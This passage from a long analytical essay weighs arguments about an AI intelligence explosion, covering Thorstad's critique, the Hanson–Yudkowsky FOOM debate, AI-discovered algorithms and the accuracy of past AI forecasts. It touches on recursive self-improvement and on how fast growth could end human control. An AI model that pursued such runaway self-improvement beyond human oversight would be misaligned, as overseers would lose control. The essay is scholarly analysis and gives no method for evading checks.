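Each s is the number of years since research began on the corresponding component. Each gap starts at 1 and shrinks, more slowly when a is larger. Every T years, a fraction φ of the components under study each reveal a new one. In the two examples, T is five or eight years, φ is 0.6 or 0.7, and D rises over a century to many times its starting value.

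The table uses a simplified version. It starts with one component, and the number of components grows by a fixed factor every five years.

| Growth in components every five years | D after 100 years, slow research (a = 25) | D after 100 years, fast research (a = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | almost 0 |
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 20 | 9 |

If the number of components keeps growing at any steady rate, D eventually rises without limit, however fast researchers work. In the 5% case with slow research, D falls until about year 54 and then begins to climb. The slowdown therefore results from assuming that the number of components never stops growing. Plebe and Perconti's formula multiplies that number by 2φ in each period, so it grows only if φ is above one half. By their own description of φ, the multiplier should be 1 + φ. They give no data to support setting φ at 0.6 or 0.7. They also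 try a version in which later components matter less and appear less often, and there D stays near 1 for a century.

A worse problem is that D counts only known components. Plebe and Perconti admit that it seems paradoxical for D to be smaller at the start of research than a hundred years later. An AI system does not get worse when a scientist discovers one more thing it cannot do. They offer another equation that counts every component from the start, then set it aside because nobody knows the total. But whatever the total is, the gap in that equation only shrinks. With 20% growth and slow research, researchers have solved the equivalent of about 3 components after 50 years and 18 after 100. Under the same assumptions, progress now accelerates until the components run out.

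The evidence for branching is a family tree of 13 models of the brain's visual system, published between 1973 and 2007. Plebe and Perconti call the selection "largely subjective". The tree shows when fields began but does not measure performance, and it leaves out systems that do not imitate the brain. The Toronto network that won the image-recognition contest in 2012 learned its own features from examples and did not combine separate models of this kind. Plebe and Perconti had acknowledged that one discovery can solve many problems at once, and named neural networks as the best example, but treated such cases as exceptions.

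They also misjudged language research. They wrote that no model in twenty years had matched the achievement of a small network that Jeffrey Elman built in 1990. Elman had trained it to predict the next word, which is how companies now begin training large language models.

### Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution

In a reply printed after the chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that the model leaves out the feedback that matters, in which AI designs AI. He also argues that diminishing returns do not fit the history of intelligence, because they would have made evolution take far longer to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to modern people than from the first brains to *Australopithecus*. The first brains appeared more than 500 million years ago and *Australopithecus* about four million years ago, so the second stage took less than a hundredth as long as the first.

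The dates are right, but they support Yudkowsky's argument less than he thinks. They show acceleration only if the most recent period brought a comparable amount of progress, and someone who thinks that vision, movement and memory are most of what a brain does will say that it did not. He also assumes that evolutionary pressure was constant. If life in larger groups made intelligence more useful to our ancestors, selection for it grew stronger, and faster progress would not mean that progress had become easier. Finally, the dates follow only the lineage that led to humans. Sharks and lizards also descend from the first animals with brains, and their intelligence did not increase in the same way.

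Yudkowsky says that technology, like evolution, produces growing outputs from roughly constant inputs. Thorstad's figures below show that this is wrong for computer chips.

His comparison with a nuclear reactor is more useful. If each neutron releases 1.0006 new neutrons on average, the reaction grows until something stops it, but at 0.9994 it dies out. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives self-improvement a similar threshold. In its model, the pace of progress is r·f(x)·e^Φ, where x is capability, r is the baseline rate of research, f is how productive direct work remains as capability grows, and Φ is the boost from AI's own contribution. Suppose one more unit of capability makes direct work 5% less productive. Progress speeds up if AI's extra help makes research 7% more productive, but slows if the extra help adds only 3%.

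By this standard, the speed of progress alone does not show whether AI research has passed the threshold, because companies can also speed up progress by spending more. The history of hominids is not evidence either way.

### Machines that design algorithms

Plebe and Perconti did consider the feedback loop near the end of their chapter. They reasoned that an explosion needs the specific ability to design algorithms, which few people have. They wrote that "not one" artificial system showed this ability, even at an early stage. They did not count programs that generate code, because people had already designed the algorithms.

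That was slightly wrong even in 2012. In 1995, Hugues Juillé's evolutionary program found a way to sort 13 items with 45 comparisons in a fixed order, one fewer than the best design known at the time. But such cases were rare, and Plebe and Perconti were describing what existed when they wrote, not claiming that more was impossible. They did treat the absence of such cases as a reason to doubt an explosion, and that reason no longer holds.

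In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and an automatic test selects the best ones to change further. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 49. In October 2026, OpenAI published a method found by AI that multiplies very large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations, compared with about n^2.37 for the previous best. Andreas Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in November that no method can have a lower exponent.

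The same month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network. The algorithm makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network, a combination computer scientists had sought for decades. Scott Aaronson quotes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

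These results refute the claim that machines can't design algorithms, and they are consistent with Yudkowsky's emphasis on the feedback loop, but they don't show that returns are rising. Bernard Chazelle's spanning-tree algorithm of 2000 was already nearly linear, with an extra factor of no more than about 4 for any network that could exist. For matrices with a million rows, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 reduces the work by a factor of about five, if the two methods are otherwise equally efficient. Earlier record-holders were faster only for matrices too large for any computer. The November proof means that further work on the exponent will gain nothing, which is an extreme case of the slowdown that skeptics describe.

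Algorithms are also unusually easy to check, because researchers can verify a proof or time a program. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that a system can improve on its own output when something independent of it judges success. Broad self-improvement is harder because the judge may need to improve too, and a system that set its own standards could mistake agreement with itself for progress. This does not rule out an explosion in abilities that can be checked, such as writing faster training code, but it makes success with algorithms a poor guide to research that has no agreed test, such as choosing which question to study.

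### Thorstad's five doubts about growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument much that earlier skeptics disputed, including that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He argues only against the claim that machine intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds ours by orders of magnitude, and gives five reasons.

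Thorstad calls the claim of an intelligence explosion extraordinary, meaning that it is improbable before anyone looks at the evidence and so needs strong evidence. At 2% a year, intelligence would take about 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In Bostrom's model, it becomes infinite in 18 months. A reader commenting on the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper objects that the world economy's long-run growth looks hyperbolic, so continued hyperbolic growth would not be extraordinary. But world population also looked hyperbolic for centuries, and the forecast that it would become infinite in 2026 was still wrong.

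**Good ideas become harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. The research effort needed to sustain Moore's law grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same slowdown, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them.

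The data are solid, but their implications depend on how fast the research effort grows. Suppose each doubling of AI capability requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, and the first takes a year. With a fixed staff, the doublings take 1 year, 1.5 years, 2.25 years and so on. If AI does the research, and each doubling of capability also doubles the research done per year, they take 1 year, 0.75 years, 0.56 years and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. If each doubling required three times as much research as the last, the doublings would take longer and longer even with AI doing the research. The same reader points out that Thorstad overlooked this in a blog post, where he wrote that harder doublings must mean a slower pace. The paper is more careful and claims only "downward pressure".

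In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technologist Ramez Naam makes the same kind of argument and arrives at a ceiling. He supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one 40% more intelligent than itself, and that AI could design one only 19% more intelligent again. The whole series would at most double the first AI's intelligence. The result is very sensitive to the exponent. If difficulty grew with intelligence to the power of 1.1 instead of 2, the same rule would allow a thousandfold increase. The ceiling also depends on each machine designing one successor and then stopping. A machine that kept working could go further, though an exponent of 2 would still rule out an intelligence explosion.

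A single bottleneck can limit how much a whole process speeds up. If nine-tenths of a process can be made instantaneous and the rest can't be made any faster, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. For example, AlphaEvolve made one routine used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut the training time by 1%. Thorstad adds that mines, factories and power plants are unlikely to become thousands of times more efficient overnight. But he goes too far when he writes that a single bottleneck would "halt" an explosion. By his own arithmetic, a tenfold gain is possible before the limit is reached, and researchers sometimes find a way to do without the slow part.

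Physics limits how far computer hardware can improve. The smallest transistors are about ten atoms across, denser chips overheat, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars. Chalmers and Kurzweil agree that physical limits exist. The dispute is over how far above human intelligence those limits lie, and the problems with one kind of transistor can't settle it.

**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** Thorstad cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modeling. In each, computing power grew exponentially while performance rose linearly. From 1972 to 2022, the number of transistors on the best chips grew by a factor of 33 million, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

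The straight lines are partly a product of the scales. Chess and Go players are rated in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invited advocates to name a measure that does grow exponentially, and METR has since published one, the time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks that models can complete. This meets his challenge as he stated it, but the computing power used for training was also growing exponentially, so the time horizon may only have grown in step with it.

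### His criticism of Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with one example, the difference between what Turing and an average person could design. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. Skeptics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall.

He also says that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design skill. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Speaking only of design skill doesn't help either, because Turing's machines had none. These objections are hard to answer, and they leave Chalmers's crucial premise with almost no direct support.

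Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, had offered a formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving AI, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Thorstad examines Bostrom's five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three are that brain emulations could improve quickly after the first one, AI could learn from larger bodies of text, and hardware could get better. Thorstad finds these plausible but sees no sign that the gains would last long enough to produce superintelligence. The other two are that a single software insight might be enough, and that AI might start to improve itself rapidly once its general reasoning was good enough. Thorstad says these merely restate the hypothesis.

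Bostrom's mathematical argument supposes that AI systems have doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. If so, recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system further, must have fallen in inverse proportion to capacity. If AI then takes over the work, effort also rises with intelligence, and growth becomes hyperbolic. Thorstad answers that effort was not constant, because research effort on chips grew 18-fold, and concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

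His correction is right, but his conclusion does not follow from it. The effort per doubling rose 18-fold, but Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort per unit of intelligence gained. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, the number added each year grew about three million times. Effort grew only 18-fold, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen nearly as fast as Bostrom assumed, and his formula would still give hyperbolic growth.

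Thorstad's argument therefore depends on his claim that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. If each doubling of the transistor count adds the same amount of intelligence, recalcitrance did rise 18-fold. Which side is right depends on how intelligence is measured, and neither has an independent reason for choosing one scale over another.

### The burden of proof and the weaker hypothesis

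Thorstad thinks advocates must give "many excellent reasons" to expect such growth, and that the hypothesis deserves low credence until they do. That is reasonable for a claim about orders of magnitude. Elsewhere he overstates his case, writing that "the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial". Bad arguments for a hypothesis do not make it false, and his five doubts all concern how fast and how far growth could go, which he does not estimate.

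One reader of the Global Priorities Institute summary asked why the growth has to be sustained, since a few days of explosive growth might be enough to end human control. A defender of the paper replied that growth that soon levels off would resemble the rise in population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. The reader answered that the break comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents, regardless of how growth continues afterward.

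Recent defenders have mostly given up the extreme version of the hypothesis. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are "highly improbable". It defends the more modest idea that recursive self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do by enough to matter for safety. In *rebooting the singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought similarly distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying and much easier to defend, but they also defend the strong version with data on machine learning and a mathematical model.

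Retreating to this weaker version is sensible, but it gives up much of what Good claimed. He wrote that human intelligence would be left far behind, and a short burst of progress might not do that. A version of the hypothesis is also no more likely to be true because it is worrying.

Ord's mathematical analysis leads him to a middle position. He expects faster-than-exponential progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the time each pass through the feedback loop takes, which makes growth to infinity somewhat less likely. In the example where doublings take 1 year, 0.75 years and so on, suppose that each doubling is one pass and that no pass can take less than three months. The acceleration would stop after five doublings, in a little over three years. Growth would then be only exponential, but with four doublings a year, it would still be 16-fold annually. Other limits would presumably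 come into play before long.

Whether progress slows also depends on how much each extra AI researcher contributes. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume that twice as many copies do about twice as much research. A commenter objected that AI copies are identical, whereas each human researcher brings new ideas, training and background. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of an imaginary talented engineer, Ava, could retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for less and less able ones. The commenter agreed that a few copies might add output in proportion but expected diminishing returns after that, because a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots and become a "literal groupthink factory". If doubling the copies raised research output by 41% instead of 100%, each doubling of capability in the four-year example would take 6% longer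 than the last, and there would be no explosion.

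## Past growth rates or causal reasoning: the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

No company is staffed entirely by AI copies, so forecasters can't measure how much research one would produce. They can look for past events that resemble the arrival of such a company, or reason from the causes that would drive its growth. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over these two methods on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in person in June 2011.

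Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and have an impact with few precedents. They disagreed over whether one AI could suddenly outgrow everyone else, which Yudkowsky called "foom". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as expecting this to take weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning, and he took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

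### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson prefers the outside view, which means forecasting from similar past cases. For example, someone estimating when they will finish their Christmas shopping would recall when they finished last year rather than imagine each trip. Psychologists have found that imagining the details tends to make such estimates more optimistic and less accurate.

For Hanson, the similar cases are the few times the growth rate of the human economy jumped. The table gives his estimates in round numbers.

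| Way of living | Began | Time for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 1,000 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years |

Growth sped up about 250-fold with farming and nearly 70-fold with industry. If the next jump were of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. In 2008 Hanson forecast a doubling time of a week to a month, and an earlier version gave a month to a year, so the method yields an order of magnitude at best. It also gives a rough date for the next jump. Foraging lasted about eight doublings and farming about ten, and world output has doubled about seven times since 1800. Hanson wrote that another jump was "perhaps overdue".

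Hanson therefore took explosive growth seriously, but he expected growth to settle at a new exponential rate and to involve the whole world economy. He guessed that brain emulations would cause the jump, because anyone with more computers could then have more skilled workers. Two or three past jumps are a very small sample, and he put the probability that the series would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

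### His distrust of new abstractions

Yudkowsky explained history in terms of "optimization", the ability to hit small targets in a huge space of possible designs. Hanson objected that hardly anyone else had used this concept, whereas economists had spent decades testing their own concepts on real cases of innovation. He argued that theories are easy to invent, so people should test them where they know a lot before relying on them where they know little.

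Hanson then tested Yudkowsky's account. Yudkowsky had ranked writing and science among the inventions that did most to speed up human history. Hanson replied that writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but could hardly have caused it, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. This was a fair test, and Yudkowsky's account did poorly.

Hanson's closest historical parallel to a self-improving AI was the work of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are not enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large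 community of builders and users. Yudkowsky found the comparison "flabbergasting". He generally argues against such cases that no invention so far has let people redesign their own brains, which do the inventing. Engelbart's experience shows that a feedback loop can be too weak to matter, but it doesn't show how strong the loop would be if the tools did the engineering themselves.

Hanson also expected gains to spread over many firms, because how far a winner pulls ahead depends largely on how easily others can copy it. Farming and industry produced less lopsided results than the rise of humans over chimpanzees, since people could copy those innovations but chimpanzees could not acquire human genes. He compared forecasts of a local explosion to the "hockey-stick" sales projections of dot-com companies. A founder can always find a model in which demand soars, but very few million-dollar investments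 return billions.

In a short comment printed after Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter in the Springer volume, Hanson applied the same method to their fear that machines with different values would become more capable than people. He replied that this problem has little to do with machines, since faster change always makes the young more powerful and more different from the old. He called people who would hold back progress until they could fix their descendants' values "value totalitarians", though he accepted that their approach deserved consideration. His comparison overlooks the fact that children inherit human brains and grow up among their parents, which keeps their values within a fairly narrow range. Muehlhauser and Salamon were worried because machines' values might fall outside that range.

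### The Lucas critique

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) answers the outside view with an argument from economics. Economists had noticed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. The US central bank then tolerated more inflation to reduce unemployment. Employers and workers came to expect the inflation and adjusted, so the trade-off no longer held, and in the 1970s the country had both high inflation and high unemployment. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas concluded that a pattern may fail once policy changes the behavior that produced it, and that forecasters should therefore model that behavior.

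Yudkowsky applies causal reasoning to Moore's law. When he first met Kurzweil, he asked why Kurzweil's chart showed computers improving at the usual pace even after $1,000 bought a billion times the computing power of a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thinks this reverses cause and effect, because engineers produce the trend and faster engineers should speed it up. A mind running a million times as fast as a human's would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, and he doubts it would still need 18 months for each new generation of chips.

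This is a strong argument that the trend would change, but it does not show by how much. Chip factories take years to build, and Yudkowsky allows that fast thinkers might spend much of their time waiting for equipment. A forecaster can use the Lucas critique to judge when to stop trusting a trend, but not to find a replacement. Yudkowsky says that finding one requires estimating the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability a system gains by using its ability to improve itself.

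### What his evidence can bear

Yudkowsky puts the human brain at only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and infers that large gains in intelligence do not always require exponentially more hardware. He also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about a fifth of the body's total. Evolution tends to divide energy so that a little more would be equally useful in any organ. If a mutation let the brain do the same work with less energy, and extra thinking were worth little, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so he concludes that better brain design must have made extra brain tissue more valuable.

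The inference is not certain, because a richer diet could also have favored larger brains by making energy easier to get. Yudkowsky concedes that even if the inference is right, it reveals very little about the size of the returns. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern people, which suggests that the pressure for larger brains had weakened. In the debate, Hanson said that a factor of four was far from enough to show that evolution had not met diminishing returns.

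Yudkowsky claims, as he also did against Plebe and Perconti, that human evolution did not slow down. One objection is that selection for intelligence may have grown stronger. He answered in 2013 with population genetics. If a mutation raises the number of surviving offspring by a fraction s, its chance of spreading to everyone is about 2s, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and takes 875 generations. With a 0.3% advantage, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to 8,750 generations. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, evolution would have nearly stopped.

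The formula limits how far the advantage in offspring can have fallen, but that advantage is not the same as the gain in intelligence. Yudkowsky acknowledges that when people compete for mates, being slightly cleverer than a rival may bring many more children. He also has to apply a result about natural selection to engineering, which is a much bigger change of cause than a new inflation policy. He argues that the work should be easier for engineers than for evolution at every stage because engineers have foresight, but he admits that it could get harder for them at a different point.

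People may also owe their lead over chimpanzees mainly to language, which lets knowledge accumulate. A species gains that ability only once, so a better brain need not bring a second leap of the same size. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have only begun to use this ability, since they can't copy a skill directly from one head to another. He may be right, but we can't tell from the history of one species.

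Chess offers better data. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, rated about 2,700 and running at 11.8 billion operations per second, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, rated 3,202 at 2.4 billion operations per second. Rybka's lead of about 500 points corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1 in its favor, with a fifth of the computing power. The ratings come from different pools of opponents, so the gap is approximate, but better software clearly made up for a large reduction in hardware. However, people wrote that software, so the case shows that improvements were possible, not that a program could find them. Yudkowsky also notes that progress sped up once programmers began to share their code, and says this moved him toward Hanson's view that gains would spread.

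Yudkowsky's evidence from Moore's law is that chip performance grew faster than the money and labor Intel spent on it, even though its engineers' brains stayed the same. Science as a whole is less encouraging, because he thinks it gains "ludicrously" little from extra scientists. He lists several possible reasons. If problems are getting harder, or if discoveries have to come one after another, extra AI researchers would not help much either. He prefers to blame bureaucracy and other human failings, which machines might not share. His case for an explosion depends heavily on this explanation, though he concedes that the sociology of science is not his field.

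### Which past cases count as similar

The outside view requires a class of similar cases, and people have proposed several for the same event.

| Class of similar cases | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Moore's law | Computing keeps improving at about its usual pace |
| The arrival of farming and industry | The world economy doubles every few weeks or months |
| Engelbart's self-improving tools | A small team gains no decisive lead |
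| Human brains among the primates | One lineage leaves all the others behind |
| Beliefs in the coming of a new world | Nothing happens |

The last reference class came from an online commenter, who gave it a success rate of 0%. Yudkowsky says he does not know how to continue once two people have chosen different classes, and that they usually end up saying, "I'm taking my reference class and going home." He trusts the outside view when a new case is at least as similar to the old ones as they are to each other, as with this year's Christmas shopping. Foraging, farming and industry differ greatly from one another, so by that standard Hanson's series is a weak basis for any forecast.

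Hanson's complaint about causal stories is equally hard to answer. Yudkowsky's account includes quantities that nobody has measured, such as how hard it is to improve a mind at each level of ability. A forecaster can choose values for these that fit the past and still predict almost any future. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

Neither man always followed his own rules. When Yudkowsky asked how Moore's law would have changed if researchers had been running on computers since 1970, Hanson cited his own growth model from 1998. Yudkowsky pointed out that the model assumed workers became cheaper but never faster, and asked how its assumptions were any better tested than his own. Hanson answered that simple models combine the number of workers and their speed into one quantity. That is normal practice in economics, but it leaves out the separate effect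 of speed, which they were arguing about.

### How to test such a theory

Yudkowsky proposed three steps for settling the dispute. Each side would first write down its position as a set of curves relating effort to results, and state which historical observations rule out which curves. Someone would then put all the positions into a common format so readers could see which assumptions lead to which outcomes. The last step would be to build a range of models wide enough to include the true one, give more weight to the simpler ones, and update on the historical record to get probabilities. He expected this process to answer a few yes-or-no questions but not to produce a timetable.

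The questions he thought most worth answering included these:

- Could an AI less intelligent than people set off an explosion because it can modify itself more easily?
- How fast would AI be improving itself when it reached roughly the human level?
- Would the early stages be smooth or jerky?
- Would the explosion happen inside one project or across the world economy?

He did not expect an answer to the question of when an explosion would come. His median date and that of his colleague Carl Shulman were 45 years apart.

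This plan partly meets Hanson's demand, because anyone proposing a causal theory would have to say what it rules out. But Yudkowsky did not carry out the plan in the paper, and he already had his answer: "AI go FOOM? Yes!" He admitted in a footnote that if a trustworthy-looking model produced a different answer, he would probably expect to find a mistake in it.

### How AI has developed since

Hanson was wrong about how AI would be built. He guessed in 2008 that brain emulation would arrive before other machine intelligence. He also expected AI to use Cyc, a database of hand-entered common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary writing. He called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models have since learned from ordinary writing, and they now prove new theorems.

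He did better at predicting how progress would spread. He expected a few successful techniques to replace the great variety of AI designs, and almost all leading language models now descend from the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Ideas also spread quickly between companies. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 and let anyone download it. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's full o1 model on many mathematics and programming tests.

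Yudkowsky had leaned toward the view that a single project would pull ahead through better algorithms, and he expected hardware to matter less. Instead, several large companies have advanced together while spending enormous sums on chips. He also argued that if a machine could predict the structure of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, trained on structures measured in laboratories, largely solved that prediction problem for single proteins, but molecular nanotechnology has not followed. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that AI became general faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson, but maintains that he came out of the debate better.

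Yudkowsky also expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to take off, and thought anything in between was unlikely. Systems such as AlphaEvolve have since contributed to AI development and have done neither. This is only weak evidence against his view, because he was describing an AI that improves without outside help, and people still do much of the work.

Neither man's main forecast has been properly tested. World output still grows by about 3% a year, far from Hanson's doubling every few weeks, and no AI does all the research needed to build its successor. Yudkowsky's paper contrasts a local explosion, in which a lead of seven days grows into an unbridgeable gap, with a global one, close to Hanson's view, in which those who fall behind catch up by buying or copying what the leaders have found. If the gap between the leading developer and its rivals widened steadily as AI took over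 more AI research, that would favor Yudkowsky's view, though outsiders might not see the gap if companies kept their best systems to themselves.

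## The record of AI forecasts and of expert opinion

Hanson and Yudkowsky both relied on their own judgment where evidence was lacking, and both made forecasts that failed. Other AI forecasters have done the same. By 2012, people had been predicting human-level AI for six decades, long enough for researchers to check whether anyone was good at it.

### Ninety-five dates

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzes the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

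The predicted dates were often fifty years apart, but about a third of the predictions, 34 of 95, put AI 16 to 25 years in the future. These included 21 of the 62 predictions by people Armstrong and Sotala counted as experts and 13 of the 33 by everyone else. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing, and that recent forecasts probably suffered from the same biases as the failed ones.

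They also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. This is some evidence against the suspicion, common among critics who compare the singularity to religion, that forecasters choose their dates out of fear of death.

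Forecasters can keep predicting AI in 20 years without contradicting themselves, even though the repetition looks like a bad habit. Suppose someone believes that the chance of success is 3.5% every year. In 1960, 1980 and 2000, that person would give roughly even odds of AI within the next 20 years. The same belief implies a 24% chance that 40 years pass without success.

The 15 failures are also weaker evidence of excessive optimism than they seem. Only forecasts that were too early could have failed by 2012, because a forecast that is too late cannot be proved wrong until AI arrives. The recorded failures would therefore all be optimistic even if just as many people had made the opposite mistake.

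### A misread column

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on an error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, noticed that the published spreadsheet did not record who was an expert. According to *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016), the column that Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, and "expert authority" was one possible entry. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Good, Kurzweil and three others were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

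AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned-up version of the data. Its editors removed duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and survey results that the original had counted as single predictions. They also added some missing predictions, which left 65. They then sorted the forecasters by field. The table gives the results for predictions made since 2000. "AGI researchers" are those working specifically on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability.

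| Group | Forecasters | Median year for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

Some of the tendency to predict about 20 years ahead remained when Armstrong redid his analysis with the correction. The groups are small but clearly differ, with 54% of the AGI researchers' predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers.

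The reason the groups differ is less clear. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests that some groups may know more, or that optimists may be more likely to enter the field. If only people who think AGI is close choose to work on it, their average forecast will be too early even if none of them reasons badly. AI Impacts (2015) estimated that such biases amount to decades. That now seems to overstate the AGI researchers' bias. None of the median dates has arrived, but the progress of the 2020s makes 2033 much easier to defend than 2101.

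Public statements are also a biased sample, since people with something exciting to say are more likely to speak up. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. In 1973 the AI researcher Donald Michie published a survey on the subject. Most of the computer scientists he asked did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right. The original dataset counted the survey as one prediction, although it covered about ten times as many people as the known public predictions from before 1980.

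### Why experts have so little advantage

Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for the poor forecasts doesn't depend on the faulty column. They drew on research by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that experts tend to be reliable when a task recurs, when they can break it into parts, and above all when they soon find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicted in 1990 that human-level AI would arrive in 2030 would have to wait forty years for an answer and would have only one chance to learn from it.

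Forecasters can make their predictions easier to test by making shorter-range predictions along the way or by building a model from parts they can check separately. Armstrong and Sotala were surprised by how few did either. Many simply stated a feeling, and others assumed AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second.

That assumption treats AI as a matter of what Armstrong and Sotala call grind, meaning hard work and money, whose results people can predict fairly well. If AI also needs insight, the date is much less certain, because nobody can predict when a new idea will come. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians rarely tried to predict when someone would prove it.

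### Famous predictions that went wrong

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases in detail. It repeats the mistaken claim about experts, because nobody had yet found the error, but the case studies do not rely on that claim.

The oldest case is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference. Its organizers included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and Marvin Minsky, who had already worked with neural networks. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems reserved for humans "and improve themselves." They thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. This forecast was decades too optimistic, but Armstrong and colleagues consider it plausible for its time because the organizers knew the machines, had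 solved related problems, and had divided the work into sensible parts.

Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, wrote a hostile report called *Alchemy and AI*. He argued that early successes in AI tended to lead to grand claims and then to disappointment, and that ambiguity in human language would be a serious obstacle. He was right about both for decades. But he also wrote that the limit of what computers could do might be near, and that researchers could do "nothing directly" toward building intelligent machines. Language models running on digital computers have since handled ambiguous language well.

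In 1965, anyone judging forecasters by their credentials would have wrongly trusted the organizers over Dreyfus. These two famous cases show that a forecaster's standing may be a poor guide to accuracy on a question like this, though they can't establish that outsiders usually do better.

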